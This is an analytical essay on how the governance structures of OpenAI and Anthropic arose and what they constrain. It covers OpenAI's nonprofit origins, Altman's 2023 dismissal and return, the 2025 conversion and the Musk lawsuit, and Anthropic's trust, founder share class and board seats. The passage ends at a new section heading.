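OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most things at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. According to its founding documents, as quoted by The Information, it was "not organized for the private gain of any person".

The founders' stated interests mostly concerned who would control the technology. Musk testified that he wanted a counterweight to Google and an AI lab free from the pressure to make profits, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI co-founder under fire in Musk trial over $30 billion stake*. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, testified that the founders didn't think any one person should control AGI. In an email that OpenAI (2024) later published, Altman proposed a board of five: himself, Musk, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and two outsiders.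 Staff would need the board's consent to release any technology that might endanger humanity.

Musk doubted the nonprofit form from the start. He replied that an ordinary company with a nonprofit alongside it would probably be better, because paying people a charity's salary plus shares in Altman's investment firm would muddle their incentives. But Greg Brockman, another founder and now OpenAI's president, told Musk in January 2018 that the "moral high ground" was their biggest tool, and that they should try their best to remain a nonprofit to keep it.

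### The 2017 bargaining over control

By 2017 the founders had decided that they needed far more computing power than they had expected. In July Sutskever proposed going from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and guessed that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware. In August OpenAI's software beat some of the world's best players at the video game Dota 2, and Musk wrote that it was time for the next step. He, Brockman and Sutskever agreed that this should be a for-profit company, but disagreed about who should run it.

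Musk wanted to be chief executive and to own 50–60% of the shares. By OpenAI's account, he said he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. He also proposed a seven-seat board. The first investors, mostly Musk himself, would choose four directors, and the other three founders would hold the remaining seats. He expected the board to grow to about 16, which would leave him with a quarter of the votes.

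Musk's own rules made that growth uncertain. New directors could join only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, that means six votes, so his four directors could have kept the board at seven, and kept his majority, for as long as they liked. He may not have intended to do this, but he was asking the others to trust that he wouldn't.

On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever wrote to Musk that his plan could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They admitted that they hadn't objected sooner because they thought their own shares were good enough and were swayed by the prospect of getting rich within two or three years. Nine minutes later Musk called off the talks. He told them to start something of their own or carry on as a nonprofit, and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to stay.

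This email is some of the best evidence about the founders' motives, because in that negotiation their interest in money conflicted with their interest in who controls AGI. By their own account, they had been putting money first until they changed their minds. The nonprofit then survived largely because the founders couldn't agree on what should replace it, though Altman replied that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

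### What Brockman wrote in his journal

Musk's lawyers emphasised Brockman's private notes from that autumn. On 6 November 2017 he recorded that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp", by which he meant a company with a public mission. He also wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him, which would be "pretty morally bankrupt".

OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) gives more of the entry and a milder reading. In this account, Musk wanted Brockman and Sutskever to commit to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats and promising not to quit for a while. They thought it would be dishonest to agree and then set up a company anyway, so they never agreed. The entry ends by ranking three options, in order of preference: a company with a suitable control structure, a well-funded nonprofit, and leaving to start something new.

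In another, more awkward entry, Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He testified that he was choosing between accepting Musk's terms and building a company without Musk. He said he thought a billion dollars would satisfy him, so beyond that he wouldn't care which option paid more. His stake in OpenAI is now worth almost $30 billion. The Miami Herald's *Musk's lawyer pushes OpenAI's Brockman to give back $29 billion* reports that Musk's lawyer repeatedly asked Brockman why he had not given the other $29 billion to the nonprofit, until the judge remarked that Brockman "hasn't really answered the question".

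People write journals for themselves, so these notes are better evidence of motive than the public statements of constitution-makers. They show that money was one of Brockman's interests, but not that it was the main one, and the size of his fortune in 2026 is weak evidence of what he expected in 2017. He and Sutskever had also just turned down a deal that would have given them shares. Altman has repeatedly said that he owns no equity in OpenAI.

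The founders also had financial ties to each other. The Indian Express' *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties* reports that in 2017 Altman gave Brockman a stake in his family investment office, then worth $10 million. The head of Musk's family office warned Musk that this would make Brockman more loyal to Altman. Brockman also owned shares in the chip company Cerebras when OpenAI was planning to buy its chips.

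### A company inside the charity

Musk left the board in early 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI announced a "capped-profit" company governed by the nonprofit. Investors could profit only up to a limit. Altman explained in a 2022 text message that he had seen no other way to raise enough capital while keeping a means of giving AGI to humanity, and that the structure also let the board cancel all the equity if safety required it.

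At the trial he argued that only a for-profit structure could raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The sums support his argument. Musk gave $38 million between 2016 and 2020 and, according to Brockman's journal, complained that he had expected to be one donor among many but had supplied 70% of the cash. Microsoft eventually invested $13 billion, about 340 times Musk's total. Musk himself wrote in December 2018 that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

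But OpenAI needed billions only because its founders wanted to lead the field, and that ambition is an interest in the wide sense. Sutskever's list of what it would take to build safe AGI began with having the best results every year. A charity that studied the safety of other people's systems could have managed with much less money. Given the founders' ambition, though, donations probably would not have been enough.

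The founders' interests explain why OpenAI took on investors, and its charitable form helps to explain why they invested in a company that a charity controlled. An ordinary start-up would have sold shares in itself. OpenAI had promised not to enrich private persons, and Brockman couldn't see how to turn it into a for-profit "without a very nasty fight". So the founders created a new company under the control of the charity, whose directors had no duty to investors and could dismiss the chief executive.

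Microsoft received substantial rights in return for its money, but no vote. According to Piedmont Exedra's (2026) coverage of testimony by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, the company received a licence to sell products based on OpenAI's technology, the right to place 20 of its employees inside OpenAI, and a part in "major decisions" that affected how it could sell the technology.

### Five days in November 2023

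On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board voted 4 to 0 to dismiss Altman, announcing that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Sutskever, one of the four, had written the others a report accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of creating an environment unsuited to developing safe AGI. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, later gave the accusation of dishonesty some support under oath. According to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, she testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review, and that she did not believe this was true.

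Microsoft had no warning. Nadella thought a director should have called him first, Courthouse News reports, because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. A board chosen by investors would almost certainly have called him, and would probably have kept Altman. The structure mattered that weekend because it let four people who owed nothing to investors remove the head of one of the world's most valuable start-ups.

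The effect did not last. Microsoft offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI, hundreds of employees said they would go, and other investors pressed for Altman's return. Five days after the dismissal, the board, including Sutskever, voted to reinstate him. Sutskever testified that he had feared the upheaval would destroy OpenAI.

It would be a mistake to infer that the directors had stopped caring about the mission. Suppose they score the outcomes, purely by how well each serves the mission, as follows:

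| Outcome | Value to the mission |
|---|---|
| Altman goes and the staff stay | 100 |
| Altman stays | 70 |
| Altman goes and the staff follow him | 10 |

If q is the chance that the staff stay, dismissing Altman is worth 100q + 10(1 − q) to the directors, which is more than the 70 they get from keeping him only if q is above two-thirds. Directors who are 90% sure the staff will stay expect 91 from dismissing him, so they do it. If hundreds of employees threaten to leave within the week and q falls to 20%, the same directors expect 28 and take him back, even though their values haven't changed.

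The directors had de jure power over who was chief executive, but no rule could make the staff work for the replacement. The staff had de facto power because they were hard to replace, and Microsoft's offer greatly increased that power. People who threaten to resign in protest usually risk their income and their projects, but OpenAI's employees could leave together for a company that had the money, the computers and a licence to much of the technology they had built.

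Microsoft had that licence because the 2019 structure had allowed OpenAI to make such deals. The nonprofit's formal control was the same in 2023 as in 2019, but each new investment made that control harder to use. In Greif and Laitin's terms, the arrangement was self-undermining. Until the directors tried to use their power, it was hard to see how much it had weakened.

This was one test, and perhaps an unusually hard one. The directors never gave Nadella a specific reason beyond their public statement. More of the staff might have accepted the decision if the directors had published Sutskever's evidence. The directors had also chosen the most drastic step open to them, and fewer people would have threatened to resign if the board had delayed a product by three months instead.

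### Who chose the new directors?

Three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman lost their seats. While negotiating his return, Altman discussed their replacements in a group text with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives, and the trial revealed most of the candidates' names. In the thread, which GeekWire describes, Microsoft's chief technology officer gave "a strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business. Nadella testified that he had objected to Greene and one other candidate because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who later joined the board.

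Altman then proposed Bret Taylor, Larry Summers (a former US Treasury secretary) and Adam D'Angelo (the only director who stayed on), and asked whether Microsoft would accept them. Microsoft's president thought Summers was too risky, but Summers still got a seat. Nadella testified that Altman had started these discussions and that the board could have ignored his suggestions. Microsoft therefore had no veto, but it had a lot of influence for a company with no formal role in choosing the charity's directors.

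Musk's lawyer asked why none of the board members Nadella had suggested had a background in safety. Nadella replied that he didn't think safety was the problem, and that he wanted a board mature enough to make sure OpenAI didn't "blow up". In November 2023, he had signalled that Microsoft would play a bigger part in OpenAI's governance because "surprises are bad" (Jones, 2023, *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance*).

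Because the dismissal failed, most of the directors who had been willing to use their power were replaced by people whom Altman and his largest investor could accept. Altman rejoined the board in 2024. Sutskever left the company that May, and OpenAI soon disbanded its Superalignment team, which had worked on how to control very powerful AI.

### Two attorneys general and the 2025 conversion

In 2024 OpenAI planned to turn its company into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that the nonprofit would no longer oversee. If structures only reflected the wishes of the powerful, we would expect this plan to have gone through, since OpenAI's leaders proposed it and the nonprofit's board had already lost one fight.

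The plan didn't go through, because OpenAI had begun as a charity. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity, and California's supervises charitable assets held there. Both reviewed the plan. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control only after "engagement and prompting" by the two officials. The department has a reason to claim credit, but OpenAI did adopt a different structure from the one it had proposed.

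The conversion took place in October 2025, and the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation. The conditions set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) make the company quite different from an ordinary Delaware public benefit corporation.

| | An ordinary PBC | OpenAI's PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors? | Stockholders | The Foundation alone, as long as it keeps a special class of shares |
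| What must directors consider on safety and security? | Stockholders' returns, people affected and the public benefit | Only the mission |
| Who can halt the release of a model? | The company's own board and managers | Also the Foundation's safety committee, even if the company's risk thresholds would allow the release |
| Who can go to court? | Stockholders with a large enough stake | Also California's attorney general, over the terms of the memorandum |

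These rules have gaps. The memorandum doesn't define a safety issue, so directors could treat a decision about how long to test a model as a commercial one. The Foundation's board may also give up its special shares. It must give California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control. This gives the attorney general time to go to court, but not a veto.

The financial terms reflect what investors wanted. OpenAI removed the cap on Microsoft's returns and gave it some rights to technology developed after AGI, which the original agreements had excluded. But Fortune (2025) reports that Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and its claim on OpenAI's consumer hardware, while OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

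The Foundation received 26% of the company, then worth about $130 billion and by May 2026 about $200 billion. OpenAI argues that this makes it one of the best-funded nonprofits in history and that it still controls the company. Whether it was a good exchange depends on how rich OpenAI becomes. Suppose (the figure is invented) that the old caps would have limited all investors together to $100 billion, with everything above that going to the nonprofit:

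| Total the company eventually pays out | Nonprofit's share with the cap | Nonprofit's share with a 26% stake |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $0 | $26 billion |
| $135 billion | $35 billion | $35 billion |
| $1,000 billion | $900 billion | $260 billion |

In this example the Foundation gains from the change if OpenAI does fairly well and loses heavily if it does spectacularly well. The cap mattered most for a future in which AGI makes its owners enormously rich, which is the future the founders had set OpenAI up to prepare for.

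The need for capital can explain why investors wanted the cap removed, but not why the Foundation kept the power to appoint directors or why those directors must ignore stockholders' returns when they decide about safety. OpenAI had those terms because its founders chose a legal form in 2015, for other reasons, that gave two officials a say ten years later. The legal form resembles the equal-pay clause in this respect, which France wanted for the sake of its industries and a court later applied to an air hostess.

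This is the clearest case in OpenAI's history of a rule that constrained the people in charge. In November 2023 the directors needed the staff's support to enforce their decision, and the staff refused. The attorneys general didn't need that support, because OpenAI couldn't easily escape their authority while it remained a charity with assets in California. They could block or delay a transaction that investors were waiting for, which gave them practical as well as legal power.

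### A verdict about timing

Musk sued in 2024, arguing that his donations had created a charitable trust, which Altman and Brockman had broken for their own enrichment, with Microsoft's help. He wanted up to $150 billion paid to charity, Altman and Brockman removed, and the conversion undone. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to block the conversion while the case was pending. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reports that she found the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but called the existence of a trust a "toss-up". She also saw signs that Musk had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself.

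The trial did not settle the question. On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. The time limit for suing was three years, according to Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

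Under the verdict form, jurors had to stop once they found that a claim had been filed too late, so they never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose or whether Microsoft had helped. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary on the case, reports that by August the court had not entered a final judgment that Musk could appeal. His claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had restricted competition were still pending, and the judge had appointed a mediator.

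OpenAI won, but its win does not mean a court approved its change of structure. A donor who thinks a charity has broken its promise may also run out of time to sue while the charity is still changing its structure. OpenAI created its for-profit company in 2019 and finished converting it in 2025.

### Two boards with many of the same people

Critics of the 2025 settlement doubt that the Foundation will use its powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control is "illusory" because there is no evidence that the nonprofit has ever imposed its values on the company. The nonprofit did try to in November 2023. Open conflicts would also probably be rare if managers avoided plans they knew the Foundation would reject, but outsiders can't distinguish that from a Foundation that never objects.

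The overlap between the two boards makes Weissman's complaint more serious. The Foundation had eight directors in May 2026, and the attorneys general required only two of them, including the chair of the safety committee, to stay off the company's board. Up to six could therefore sit on both. If one of them thought the company was being reckless, he would have to act against a board he belonged to and decisions he had probably voted for. California's answer is to have the company's own compliance officer and outside lawyers train shared directors each year on their duties to the mission.

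The safety committee has a better claim to independence. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the company's board meetings but not serve on the board, and he must receive everything its directors receive. The committee still depends on OpenAI's employees to tell it what a model can do. In July 2026 OpenAI moved its safety teams under its research organisation, so the people who look for problems that could delay a model now report to the part of the company that builds it. That may bring safety work into a project earlier, or make it harder for the teams to deliver bad news. The conditions set by the attorneys general protect the committee's power to halt a release but don't cover who manages the safety teams.

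In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, joined the Foundation's board. He has the expertise that Musk's lawyer had found missing from Nadella's suggestions, although one director can't outvote the rest. His appointment may also matter for the rule about overlap, which OpenAI had until late October 2026 to meet. Delaware asked for two directors who serve only the Foundation, and a newcomer could be one of them. California asked for Kolter and one "current" director, which probably means someone who was already on the board when the agreement was signed in October 2025.

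## Whose interests shaped Anthropic's structure, and what does it bind?

Anthropic's seven founders all came from OpenAI. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had written most of OpenAI's charter, according to Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. They founded Anthropic in 2021 as a public benefit corporation (PBC). Unlike OpenAI, it has never been a charity, so no attorney general can review its plans on behalf of a charity's beneficiaries, as Delaware's did with OpenAI's. Anthropic has tried to protect its mission mainly by controlling who votes on what.

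In 2023 Anthropic set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Investors don't choose the trustees, but the trustees can override investors to protect the company's stated mission. Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that it wanted its directors to balance profit and public benefit properly when their decisions would reach far beyond the company.

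The founders themselves gained formal control three years later. Before going public, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a structure giving the founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026). Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts the total raised at more than $107 billion, a record, and the company's value at around $1.5 trillion.

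### Five kinds of share

Anthropic's prospectus, the document that describes a company to prospective investors, sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | A share of the profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | General matters, with 49.9% of the votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
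| F | The Founder LLC (one share) | General matters, with 50.1% of the votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Choosing and removing most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | No |

The seven founders own the Founder LLC. Each has one vote on how to use the LLC's Class F share, so any four can decide, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Anthropic can issue any number of new Class A shares without reducing the founders' 50.1%.

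Public investors matter when the founders can't agree. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains that the Class F votes then split in the same proportion as the Class A votes. Suppose one founder has left, the other six are split three to three over a merger, and Class A holders favour it by 60% to 40%. The Class F votes also split 60 to 40 in favour, and the merger goes through.

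A founder can lose membership of the LLC by leaving Anthropic, dying, selling too many shares or giving the others "cause" for removal, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. But Lichtenberg calculates that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say. The Class F share disappears once the LLC has had fewer than three founders as members for 90 days.

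Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, are among the largest owners but have no ordinary votes. They have power in practice because they supply much of the computing that Anthropic needs. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, quotes a report that the company has agreed to spend $111 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon whether or not it uses the capacity. Those contracts also make the suppliers depend on Anthropic, since they would lose a very large customer if it failed. Still, a company can have influence without a vote, as Microsoft did at OpenAI when it helped to bring Altman back.

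### Who chooses the seven directors?

The board of directors has seven seats, and the listing changed who fills some of them. The column for the earlier arrangement draws on *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a reading of the company's charter as it stood in October.

| Seats | Who chose them before the listing | Who chooses them now |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president) | Common shareholders | Class F and Class A holders, so in practice the founders |
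| 1 | Preferred shareholders, who had chosen Yasmin Razavi | Class F and Class A holders, so in practice the founders |
| 3 (Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan) | The trust | The trust |
| 1 (vacant in October) | The trust | The trust, with the consent of the board's nominating committee |

Preferred shareholders are investors who bought shares with special rights while the company was private. They used to have their own director, and public investors have no equivalent.

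The last seat matters most because the trust and the founders otherwise have three directors each. Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trust nominates this director but cannot appoint or remove anyone in the seat without the nominating committee's consent, and that the founders will probably control that committee. The trust therefore has a free choice of only three of the seven directors. Most accounts of the prospectus credit it with four, which is correct only if this nominee is counted.

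Nasdaq normally expects a listed company to have an independent nominating committee, but it exempts a "controlled company", in which one holder can elect most of the board. According to KSL, Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, and is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a founder, on the committee. So the trust's formal control of the board is the reason she may help decide whom the trust can appoint.

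The trust can't dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic said this in a 2023 statement to TheWrap (*After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*), and NDTV Profit reads the prospectus the same way. The directors could dismiss him, but that takes four votes when all seven seats are filled. The three directors whom the trust chooses freely would need a fourth vote from a director the nominating committee had accepted or one the founders had elected.

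Consenting to a director's appointment doesn't guarantee his vote. Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI with Sam Altman and still voted to dismiss him. But if the seventh director sided with the founders in a dispute about safety, the trust could not replace him unless the committee agreed. The law professor Stavros Gadinis told Head Topics that the trust can hold Anthropic accountable on safety only up to a point.

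### Could investors remove the trust?

From the start, a large majority of Anthropic's stockholders could amend the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), in which the trust's designers explained their work, calls this provision "a kind of failsafe" that protects stockholders from the trustees. The designers made the required majority grow over time because they thought a firmer commitment would be needed as the technology became more powerful.

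Critics call the failsafe that lets stockholders overrule Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust a kill switch. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. In October 2026, loops found no such failsafe in the charter and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

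Reports in September 2026 put the threshold at 85% of the voting power. The listing then changed who had votes, so it matters what the 85% is a percentage of. A rough calculation is possible from the figures in the press:

- Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) gives a value of about $1.1 trillion without stock options and the like. At $83 a share, that is about 13.3 billion shares.
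- Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) reports that Amazon's 1.92 billion shares are 34% of the non-voting stock. There are therefore about 5.6 billion Class N shares, which leaves 7.7 billion in Class A.
- The founders hold about 1.7 billion Class A shares between them, according to the list in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

The founders have promised to give 80% of their shares to charity. The last column shows the position after they have done so, assuming the recipients vote independently of them.

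| What the 85% might be a percentage of | The most that everyone else could reach now | After the founders' gifts |
|---|---|---|
| All votes on general matters, including Class F | 39% | 48% |
| Class A votes only | 78% | 96% |
| All Class A and Class N shares, as if each had a vote | 87% | 97% |

If "voting power" has its usual meaning, the first row applies, and investors can't use the failsafe without the founders. At present, they could do so only in the third case, and they would then need almost every other shareholder to agree. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which holds about 6% of these shares, could block them by refusing.

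The founders' 1.7 billion shares include some options and shares that they don't fully own yet, so the true figures for everyone else are a little higher. That could matter in the second row, but not in the first, where Class F alone prevents investors from reaching 85%.

In the first row, the founders couldn't reach 85% alone either, because they would have 61% of the votes and would need about three-fifths of the rest. But thezvi, who read the prospectus closely, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees vote on special matters through their Class E shares, which they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity.

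The failsafe's designers meant it to protect investors from trustees who went too far. If thezvi is right, investors can no longer use it alone, while the people the trust is supposed to oversee may be able to use it without investors. They would need employees to agree. The employees who have pledged most of their stock to charity may care most about the mission, but they also work for the founders.

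### Is this for the mission or for the founders?

Anthropic's designers described the failsafe in print nearly three weeks before Altman's dismissal, so they could not have written it in response. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company's 2023 announcement, says that Anthropic had been developing the trust since the company was founded.

The dismissal showed who valued the differences from OpenAI. That weekend Anthropic's investors and clients kept asking its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there, and Time reports that he told them it could not. The law professor Gillian Hadfield, who had talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that stability was a key aim, though she thought a repeat was possible. From an investor's point of view, OpenAI's trouble was that its directors used their power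 over the chief executive. A promise that this can't happen serves investors and customers and makes the founders' jobs more secure, but it also means the guardians have less power to protect the mission.

The founders justify the Class F share by arguing that investors will sooner or later demand things that are bad for humanity, and that somebody has to be able to refuse. The prospectus describes the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It warns investors that the structure may lead to decisions that conflict with their financial interests, even in the long term. As an example, it says Anthropic has chosen not to build image and video generators, which would sell, so that it can use the computing power for research and safety.

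The founders also point to their pledge to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares. At the listing price their combined holdings were worth about $140 billion, so they would give away roughly $112 billion and keep about $4 billion each. (Together they also sold nearly $2 billion of stock in the listing.) If delaying a model for safety reasons cut the company's value by 10%, a founder with $20 billion in shares would lose $2 billion without the pledge but only $0.4 billion with it.

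That does reduce his interest in money. But the other $1.6 billion comes out of what he can give to causes he believes in, so a founder who wants to do a lot of good with his fortune still has a reason to want a high share price. The pledge doesn't reduce his interest in control, because the LLC lets him give away his shares and keep his vote.

Critics reply that the people the structure is supposed to constrain wrote its rules. That alone doesn't show that the rules fail, just as it didn't for the ruler who created a parliament to get a loan. The criticism is more useful when it separates the parts of the structure that are necessary for the mission from those that only the founders need.

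Protecting the mission from investors requires someone else, either the trust or the founders, to have the votes. It doesn't require the founders' consent to the trust's choice of a fourth director, which Anthropic could have left to the trust alone. The consent rule protects the founders from the trust, so it is better evidence of an interest in control than the Class F share is.

The founders could answer that trustees can go wrong too. Nobody outside the trust elects them, and the public they are meant to serve can't remove them. Someone who sincerely believed in the mission might not want five self-selected people to have an unchecked majority on the board of such a powerful company. That argument would justify a check on the trust, but it doesn't explain why the founders should exercise it rather than a court or an independent committee.

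The timing fits an explanation based on bargaining power. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* notes that Anthropic's leaders had never before held extra votes. They got them when the company was worth nearly a trillion dollars and investors were eager to buy. By then they were in much the same position as the successful chief executive in Hermalin and Weisbach's model.

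Investors may also have thought founder control was good for them. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on American technology companies that have listed since 1980. Those with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while the rest trailed comparable shares by 2.4. This could easily be a selection effect, because founders can insist on extra votes only when investors badly want their shares.

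The listing made it much cheaper for stockholders to sue over a public benefit corporation's balancing duty. In May 2026, when Anthropic was valued at $965 billion, the required 2% stake would have cost about $19 billion. Now that the company is listed, $2 million of stock is enough, or about 24,000 shares, so a small group of people who care about the mission could buy enough to sue. They would probably lose, because directors can easily meet the duty.

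Recruitment is another plausible motive, because people who worry about AI may prefer to work for a company with visible safeguards. In May 2024 Jan Leike left OpenAI, complaining that safety had taken second place to products, and he soon joined Anthropic. His move shows that a reputation for safety can attract senior researchers, but it is weak evidence that the trust attracts them, since he may have joined for the people and the research.

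### Has the trust changed any decisions?

The trust has acted most clearly through its appointments. In late 2023 it chose one of Anthropic's five directors, and Anthropic said the trust would be able to choose a majority by 2027. Directors chosen by the trust became a majority on 14 April 2026, when it appointed Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The business ethics professor Ewan Kingston judged that the trust had "kinda" kept to what was promised.

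The majority lasted less than seven weeks. In May Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned, apparently because of a conflict of interest. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. Under the charter as loops describes it, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, breaks ties, so his side would have won any vote that split the board along those lines until the trust filled the seat. The seat was still empty in October, when the company was about to make the largest changes to its governance since 2023.

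There is no sign that anyone stopped the trust from filling the seat. The trustees may have been waiting for the right person, or for the new rules. But if they had expected a serious conflict with management, they probably would not have left the seat that gave them a majority empty for five months.

It is also hard to say how the board would differ if the founders had chosen every member. Hastings co-founded Netflix, Narasimhan runs a drug company, and Liddell worked in Donald Trump's first White House. Many large companies would be pleased to have them as directors. Narasimhan and Liddell make up the board's committee on safety and risk. Narasimhan's experience with medicines, where regulators can refuse to approve a product, may well be useful there, but the founders could have chosen him for the same reason.

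The trustees are mostly experts in running or advising institutions. In October 2026 they were Neil Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former central banker Ben Bernanke and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, and one seat was vacant. Paul Christiano, now on the OpenAI Foundation's board, was a trustee in 2023. In thezvi's view, the trust looks like a good body for governance but not for AI safety. This makes the trustees less likely to overrule management on a technical question, such as whether a model is safe to release.

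Accounts of the trust's wider powers differ. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a Swiss magazine's German version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can stop company decisions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that, according to the prospectus, the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Both accounts could be right if the trust acts through the directors it chose. According to loops, Anthropic must tell the trust in advance about certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which would give those directors time to object.

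Anthropic gave only a limited group access to Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and trustees are said to have encouraged this. This is the most interesting claim about the trust's influence, but it is difficult to check because the trust doesn't have to make any public filings about its work. In the passage of the prospectus that The Straits Times reports, Anthropic presents the limited release as its own decision.

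Even if the trustees encouraged it, management had plenty of reasons of its own to do it. The founders say they care about such dangers, and a company whose model helped criminals break into hospitals or banks would face lawsuits and angry customers. Encouragement would have made a difference only if the founders were undecided or had wanted a wider or earlier release. We would therefore learn far more about the trustees' influence from evidence of a disagreement than from evidence that everyone was in favour.

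The trust's role in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for testing and securing more powerful models, is no clearer. Anthropic announced the policy and the trust together in 2023 and said from the beginning that it expected to revise the policy often. *The Filing*, a post on the blog thesythesis.ai, reports that the trust can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. Such a review would help trustees find out what management is doing, but it wouldn't let them forbid it. It is unclear whether the trustees have ever changed or prevented a revision.

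Like the OpenAI Foundation, the trust may still have an effect that outsiders can't see, if managers avoid plans that its directors would oppose. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Head Topics that the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly. Wars tested English kings in the same way. Limiting Mythos presumably cost Anthropic some sales, but its revenue still grew enormously in 2026.

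### When the founders leave

The trust may bind Anthropic's future managers more tightly than its present ones. When the Class F share disappears, the employees' Class E shares will disappear too, and the founders and employees will no longer be able to combine to overrule the trustees. The trust's own share does not expire. KSL reports that directors will then serve staggered three-year terms, with only about a third of the board up for election each year, which will slow any takeover of the company.

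Public investors will then have all the votes on general matters. They could use the failsafe without the founders if they could still assemble the large majority it requires. The prospectus also allows for the possibility that the trust's share itself goes away, to "preserve long-term flexibility", though directors would still have to follow the public benefit rules.

The law professor Jesse Fried, discussing OpenAI in Fortune (2026), argues that a governance arrangement has to work over decades and that one should imagine successors less congenial than the people in charge now. By that standard, Anthropic's trust is worth more than its record so far suggests.

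Anthropic created the trust for moments when its decisions would affect the whole world, but thezvi thinks the company expects AI to transform the world well before the Class F share expires. If so, the founders will still be choosing three of the seven directors when those moments arrive, and will probably have a say in choosing a fourth.

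## Should an AI developer's structure be read as a cause of safe behaviour?

Anthropic's trust has never visibly overruled the company's founders, and OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive once but took him back within five days. The legal scholar Weiss points out in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026) that two companies are too few to isolate the effects of their structures. So scholars have mostly argued about what such structures could do in principle, given who depends on whom for money and work. Their arguments, and comparisons with other AI developers, suggest that a company's structure is better evidence of what its founders wanted than of what makes it careful.

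### Four readings of the same structure

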